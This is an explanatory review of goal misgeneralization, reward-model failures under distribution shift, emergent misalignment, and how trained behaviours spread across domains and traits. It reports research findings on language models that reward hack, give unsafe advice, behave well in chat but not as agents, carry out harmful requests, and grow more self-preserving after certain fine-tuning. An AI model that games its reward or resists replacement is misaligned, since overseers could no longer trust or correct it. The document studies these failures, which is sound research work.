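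There is also a good case that goal misgeneralization is an ordinary robustness problem. Langosco and colleagues compare it to supervised models that rely on unreliable features, and call existing research on out-of-distribution generalization "largely complementary" to theirs. They suggest that learning invariant features might help an agent find the true cause of its reward. Shah and colleagues classify goal misgeneralization as a subproblem of robustness and cite the section on distributional shift in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Their paper includes the case of a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from.

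Each side seems right about a different kind of method. Changing which feature a system relies on can correct its goal, because a goal such as "go right" also depends on a feature. But the goal stays the same if a method only keeps perception or navigation working under new conditions.

### More varied training

The most direct remedy is to train on cases in which the proxy fails. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the CoinRun agent became much more likely to pursue it. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the rightmost 20% of each level, and their agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

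Other proxies are harder to train away. The mouse kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested similar games in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They found that, to prevent misgeneralization with ordinary training, the proxy and the true goal had to conflict in about 1% of training levels in one game and about 10% in two others.

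For this to work, the developer must know which feature to vary. The team knew to vary the coin's position because they had fixed it on purpose. Shah and colleagues point out that researchers often fail to include the relevant variety even in image classification, and that countless features of the world stay fixed throughout training. For instance, a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic might learn to book restaurants rather than to follow its user's preferences. Ngo and colleagues add that some proxies could persist through very broad training. Many real tasks require resources, so training on more of them could keep reinforcing the goal of acquiring resources.

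### Learning several explanations

If the training data fit several goals, a developer can try to find more than one of them and choose later. A poster at the 2022 workshop, which the NeurIPS schedule lists as "Diversity through Disagreement for Better Transferability", does this for classifiers. In the full paper, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, call the method D-BAT. They train one model as usual, then train another to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled data from outside the training distribution. With two classes, the penalty for agreement on an unlabelled example is

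−log( p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0) )

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to class 0, and so on. If both models give 90% to the same class, the penalty is about 1.71. If they give 90% to opposite classes, it falls to 0.20. A second model that relied on the same feature as the first would keep paying the higher penalty, so it has to find another feature that also explains the training labels.

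In one test every handwritten digit had its own colour during training and a random colour afterwards. An ordinary model scored 12.3%, barely above guessing, while the better D-BAT model scored 90.2%. The method also did well on the tumour detection task from WILDS. Using unlabelled images from the test hospital, it raised accuracy there from 80.3% to 93.1%, and with images from a different hospital it still reached 88.8%. (The ordinary model was already well above the 70.3% of the original benchmark.)

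The developer needs unlabelled data in which the features appear in new combinations, but doesn't need to name the misleading feature in advance. The results depend heavily on how closely those data match the coming shift. On images that paired a digit with a car or truck, D-BAT raised accuracy from 50.0% to 73.3% when it had unlabelled images like those in the test set, but only to 58.0% when the unlabelled photographs showed other things, such as frogs and cats. Pagliardini and colleagues also warn that a poor choice of unlabelled data can introduce a new shortcut, because the second model may learn to tell the two datasets apart and disagree with the first model on one of them.

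*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared D-BAT with DivDis, a similar method that makes the models' predictions statistically independent instead of opposed. D-BAT worked best when the misleading feature always pointed to the wrong answer in the unlabelled data, and DivDis worked best when it did so half the time. Outside these conditions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, and a developer without labels can't easily check which condition holds. Using the second-best network design or pretraining method lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and learning more than two hypotheses brought no meaningful gain.

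Armstrong and colleagues applied the general idea to CoinRun. Their agent recorded the first 50 time steps of 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward. A proprietary algorithm compared these recordings with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each and chose the coin function. After further training on that function, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. An agent that maximised the average of the two functions, with no human choice, did so in 65.4%.

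They cite DivDis but not D-BAT. Yoonho Lee and Chelsea Finn, who helped create DivDis, were both among the organisers of the 2022 workshop. The algorithm is proprietary, so it is hard to say how close it is to either method.

The paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", is too strong for a result in one game. Armstrong and colleagues didn't test an agent trained with randomly placed coins from the start, so it is unclear how many of the remaining failures come from a wrong goal and how many from a lack of skill. Still, one bit of human feedback improved the result by about six percentage points. The feedback was easy to give because there were only two candidates and each could be shown in a picture. Shah and colleagues discuss a related approach, in which a system keeps many hypotheses and defers to people whenever the hypotheses conflict, but warn that such a system may become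 too cautious to be useful.

### Training against the worst case

Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for a method that finds the deciding levels automatically. They explained mathematically why ordinary training fails. Suppose the total reward in each level is between 0 and 1, and a share α of training levels are deciding ones. An agent that always follows the proxy loses no reward in the other levels and at most 1 in each deciding level, so its average loss is at most α. In practice, training stops at some small distance ε from the best possible average reward. If α ≤ ε, training can stop with an agent that follows the proxy.

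For example, if 1% of levels are deciding levels, that agent loses at most 0.01 on average. If every level in use is a deciding level, and the agent loses more than 0.5 in each by following the proxy, its average loss rises above 0.5.

Their alternative uses regret, the gap between the best achievable result in a level and what the agent achieves:

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

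An agent's regret in a level is the gap between the highest expected total reward any policy could get there and the agent's own. An adversary picks the levels where regret is highest, and the agent trains to reduce it. An agent that heads for the corner instead of the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing such levels. If training gets within ε of the optimum against a perfect adversary, the agent's expected regret is at most ε under any mixture of the available levels. Regret works better here than low reward because an adversary seeking low reward could fill training with mazes nobody can solve.

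In experiments with imperfect adversaries, the method did better than ordinary training in most cases. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all the regret-based versions generalized correctly when 1% of levels were deciding ones, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The strongest version, which could edit levels and had access to the best achievable score in each, remained robust in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was a deciding one.

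Knowing the best possible score is unrealistic outside simple games. Versions that had to estimate it from the agent's own best attempts did worse, and in the keys-and-chests game one of them did worse than ordinary training. The agent rarely scored high in the deciding levels by chance, so the adversary underestimated how much better the agent could have done.

The developer doesn't have to know the proxy or which levels distinguish it from the intended goal, but the simulator must be able to produce those levels. The method failed when training contained none of them and the adversary's edits couldn't create any. The guarantee also covers only shifts within the levels that the adversary can reach.

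Finally, the reward has to be right in the deciding levels. In a maze, the program has the cheese's location and can assign the reward correctly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that practical reward functions may be wrong in these rare cases, and an adversary that seeks out such cases would then train the agent on the errors.

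## Reward models and language models under distribution shift

A program can compute the right reward in a maze but not for a helpful answer, so developers of language models rely on reward models trained on human preferences. A reward model learns from answers that people have already compared. Training the language model then changes its answers, so the reward model soon has to score text unlike its training data, which is itself a distribution shift.

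Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues studied this shift in *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, a paper at the 2023 workshop. The full version is *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023). They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preferences, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. When tested on summaries of Reddit posts, the largest reward models agreed with human preferences 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, so a developer would have no reason to choose one over another based on these scores.

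The team then used each reward model for best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. They also had the other reward models score the winning summaries:

| Summaries to choose from | Score from the model that chose | Models with the same pretraining | Models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
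| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

When a reward model picks the best of 64 summaries, only about three-quarters of the apparent improvement shows up in the scores of reward models from other pretraining runs. A summary can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and a larger set is more likely to include an overrated one. Two reward models with different pretraining picked the same summary out of 16 only 40% of the time.

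Reinforcement learning can move the language model much further from where it started. Developers usually limit this by maximising

average reward − λ × distance from the original model

where the distance measures how much the probabilities of different outputs have changed. Eisenstein and colleagues trained with a single small reward model and had a much larger one judge the summaries. When they relaxed the penalty from λ = 0.1 to λ = 0.01, the larger model's average score fell from −0.40 to −1.78. The language model had learned to exploit the small reward model's errors, which researchers call reward hacking.

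Reward model failure differs from the CoinRun failure, where the reward was correct but the agent learned the wrong goal. A reward model becomes less accurate out of distribution, as a tumour detector does at a new hospital. But a capable language model is training on the reward model's scores, so the loss of accuracy causes an alignment failure in the language model.

### Why ensembles help only partly

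If reward models make different mistakes, averaging several of them should cancel out some of the mistakes. But scores from different models may not be comparable. Reward models are trained on people's choices between answers, which constrain only the differences between scores, so adding any constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt fits the data equally well. Eisenstein and colleagues made the scores comparable by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

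They then used the average of five reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries. When the five had different pretraining, the chosen summary beat one from the original language model 90.0% of the time, as scored by the larger reward model. The rate was 87.3% when the five shared their pretraining and 85.3% with a single reward model. In the reinforcement learning test, relaxing the penalty still lowered the score from the larger reward model, but only from −0.37 to −0.82.

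The larger reward model had been trained on the same preference data, so it might share some of the errors. The team therefore repeated the comparison using PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those preferences. Ensembles still did better than single reward models, but PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model had.

An ensemble of reward models does not correct errors that all its members make. About 8% of the answers in one preference dataset were lists, and lists were no more common among the preferred answers than among the rejected ones. After training against an ensemble, the language model gave roughly half of its answers as lists. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and led the model to leave out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

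Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members usually disagree on borderline cases near their training data, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from it. Reinforcement learning causes this problem by moving the language model's outputs into those distant regions. Estimating accuracy from the agreement of three classifiers has the same weakness. D-BAT directly trains models to disagree, whereas changing the random seed only makes disagreement possible.

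### From chat to agents

Reward hacking can also affect behaviour far outside the task where a model learned it. This is a case of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad examples from one narrow domain leads to bad behaviour in many others. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) credits the discovery to Jan Betley, Niels Warncke and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to write code with security vulnerabilities and found that the models then misbehaved on many subjects.

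*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced the effect with reward hacking in a simple training environment. Inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to adopt it generally, reduced the misalignment. Fine-tuning on synthetic documents failed to do the same, even though behavioural tests suggested the model had absorbed the belief the documents were meant to teach.

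In "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL" (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether ordinary safety training would repair such a model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young report in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) that MacDiarmid's team found that standard training from human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat evaluations but not in agentic tasks, where a model acts through tools.

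Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that this kind of gap is to be expected. Feedback training typically compares two short answers to one short prompt. An agent reads a long stream of files and messages, acts through tools over many steps, and relies on a scaffold, the software that supplies its memory and instructions. In one of their examples, a questionnaire tells a model that a safer version will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent would have to infer that it was about to be replaced from a cheerful email about an upgrade, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy.

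They also cite experiments in which models that usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out as agents. They call the evidence preliminary and the general size of the gap unclear. Training models as agents is the obvious remedy, but a company's customers can put its model into scaffolds the company has never seen.

More agent training may also help less than hoped. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compared agents that imitated a safe teacher with agents that imitated an unsafe one, in settings including a simulated quadcopter and a language model doing customer-relations work. The two teachers were similarly easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks. The paper's explanation is that what counts as safe depends on the task in complicated ways. A safe quadcopter needs a new route around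 the dangerous areas when its destination changes, while an unsafe one can ignore those areas.

### A model built to fail

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built models whose good training results don't generalize. They fine-tuned a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" correctly answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. At first, the model played each character about half the time.

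The team then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. Rewarding correct answers under label B had the opposite effect.

Their simplified mathematical model explains why. If wᵢ is the probability of playing character i, and ηᵢ is the adjustable parameter that controls this probability, training changes the parameter at the rate

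dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

where rᵢ is the character's average reward in training and r̄ is the average over all characters. Behaviour under label B has no effect on this equation. Alice earns more than Bob under label A, so training makes the model play Alice, who also refuses everything labelled B.

In another version, the labels were years. Training on questions from 2025 and then 2026 improved accuracy on each year in turn, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero. This is evidence against the idea that developers can keep up with a changing world by regularly training on recent data.

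Barzdukas and colleagues call their constructions "deliberately simple and artificial". They added the refusals themselves, so the experiment shows that this failure is possible but not how likely it is. As in the Anthropic result, training improved behaviour only in the setting where it took place, but the cause could be quite different.

### Accuracy on the line

Failures of this kind would be easier to manage if developers could predict them from what they can already measure. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), including the workshop organisers Sagawa and Koh, found that a model's out-of-distribution accuracy can often be predicted from its in-distribution accuracy. They compared the two for more than 3,000 models, after converting both with the probit function. The probit of a percentage is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to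 its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 15.9% becomes −1.

On many datasets the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 1,060 image classifiers tested on a newly collected version of their benchmark, the line explained 99.7% of the variation. Changing the training time, the amount of data or the type of model generally moved a model along the line but not off it. In the tumour detection task, however, models that scored 95% at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the new one.

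Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, applied this method to emergent misalignment, replacing accuracy with the rate of a bad behaviour:

probit(out-of-domain rate) = a + b × probit(in-domain rate)

They fine-tuned five models: Qwen2.5 in two sizes, Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Falcon Mamba. In one set of experiments, they trained the models on data containing unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on that topic and on others, such as cooking or home repairs. Another set used sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

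When the team pooled all five models, R² was at least 0.9 in all 14 of their main comparisons. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were weaker, with a median R² of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line's predictions were worse than using the left-out model's own average for every prediction. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both behaviours. Fitting the line requires test results from the other domain, so developers can't use the method to predict problems in a domain nobody has thought to test.

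Standard ways of restraining fine-tuning barely changed the slope b. They reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by making the model learn less of what it was trained on. Choosing which layers to train made more difference. When the team trained only the first three layers on medical advice and tested on home repairs, b was 0.63, compared with 0.37 for only the last three. If a is −1 in both cases, the slopes give these out-of-domain rates:

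| In-domain rate | First layers (b = 0.63) | Last layers (b = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|
| 84.1% | 36% | 26% |
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 15.9% | 5% | 9% |

The smaller slope helps only when the model has learned the bad behaviour well. The actual intercepts can differ, so Mukherjee and colleagues also compared pairs of models with nearly equal in-domain rates. Across all pairs, training the last layers lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of only 2 points. Among pairs where both in-domain rates were at least 50%, the median reduction was 28 points.

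There are other reasons for caution. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference. The measured rates also depend heavily on how answers are judged. The main evaluation classed 25.4% of a large set of answers as unsafe, but only 4.3% met a stricter definition of misalignment from earlier research, although the linear pattern remained. The slope also fell towards later layers when the team trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Training only late layers may therefore limit the spread of useful skills, which developers normally want, as well as the spread of bad behaviour.

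### Two uses of selective training

The 2022 workshop already included research on which layers to train when adapting a pretrained model to a new distribution with a small amount of data from it. The NeurIPS schedule lists a poster by Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*. The usual approach is to train the last few layers, but they found that the best choice depends on the type of shift. For corrupted images, training only the first few layers worked best. Their explanation is that training more parameters on little data can make a model forget useful things it learned in pretraining.

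Lee and colleagues wanted a model to do well on the distribution it was being adapted to, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues wanted to stop a behaviour from spreading beyond its training domain. The same tool can serve both purposes, but good performance on the new distribution is little evidence that a behaviour has stayed within its training domain. A developer who picks the layers that adapt best to new data therefore still has to check what else the model has learned.

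### Predicting changes in other traits

Mukherjee and colleagues followed one behaviour from topic to topic. Hunter and colleagues studied how training one trait affects a different one, which is harder to predict. They call this effect spillover, and they studied it across 24 traits, including cooperation, power-seeking and risk-taking, in three language models. In the main comparison, they fine-tuned a model on 50 examples of one trait and measured the change in all the others.

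They then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast the changes. It could read the definitions and test questions but not the results. Its best forecasts had a rank correlation of about 0.35 with the observed changes, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship. Results from the same experiment on the other models predicted the changes much better, with a correlation of 0.71. So spillover is fairly consistent across these models, but Claude could not work out most of the pattern from a description of the experiment.

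Much of this regularity had little to do with the specific trait. Using the average change from training on all the other traits as the prediction gave a correlation of 0.58. In one model, Qwen3.5-9B, these average changes pointed strongly towards its state before its developers trained it to be an assistant. Fine-tuning may partly undo that earlier training, whatever the new examples are about.

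Some harmless-looking traits had worrying effects in all three models. Training the models to be cooperative made them more willing to help with harmful requests, and training them to claim sentience increased self-preservation. The training examples probably carried hints of other traits, and the team ran each experiment only once, so individual effects are less certain than the overall pattern. Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety evaluations after any fine-tuning. Their tests, like those of Mukherjee and colleagues, scored written answers to questions, so it is unknown whether either pattern holds when the models act as agents.
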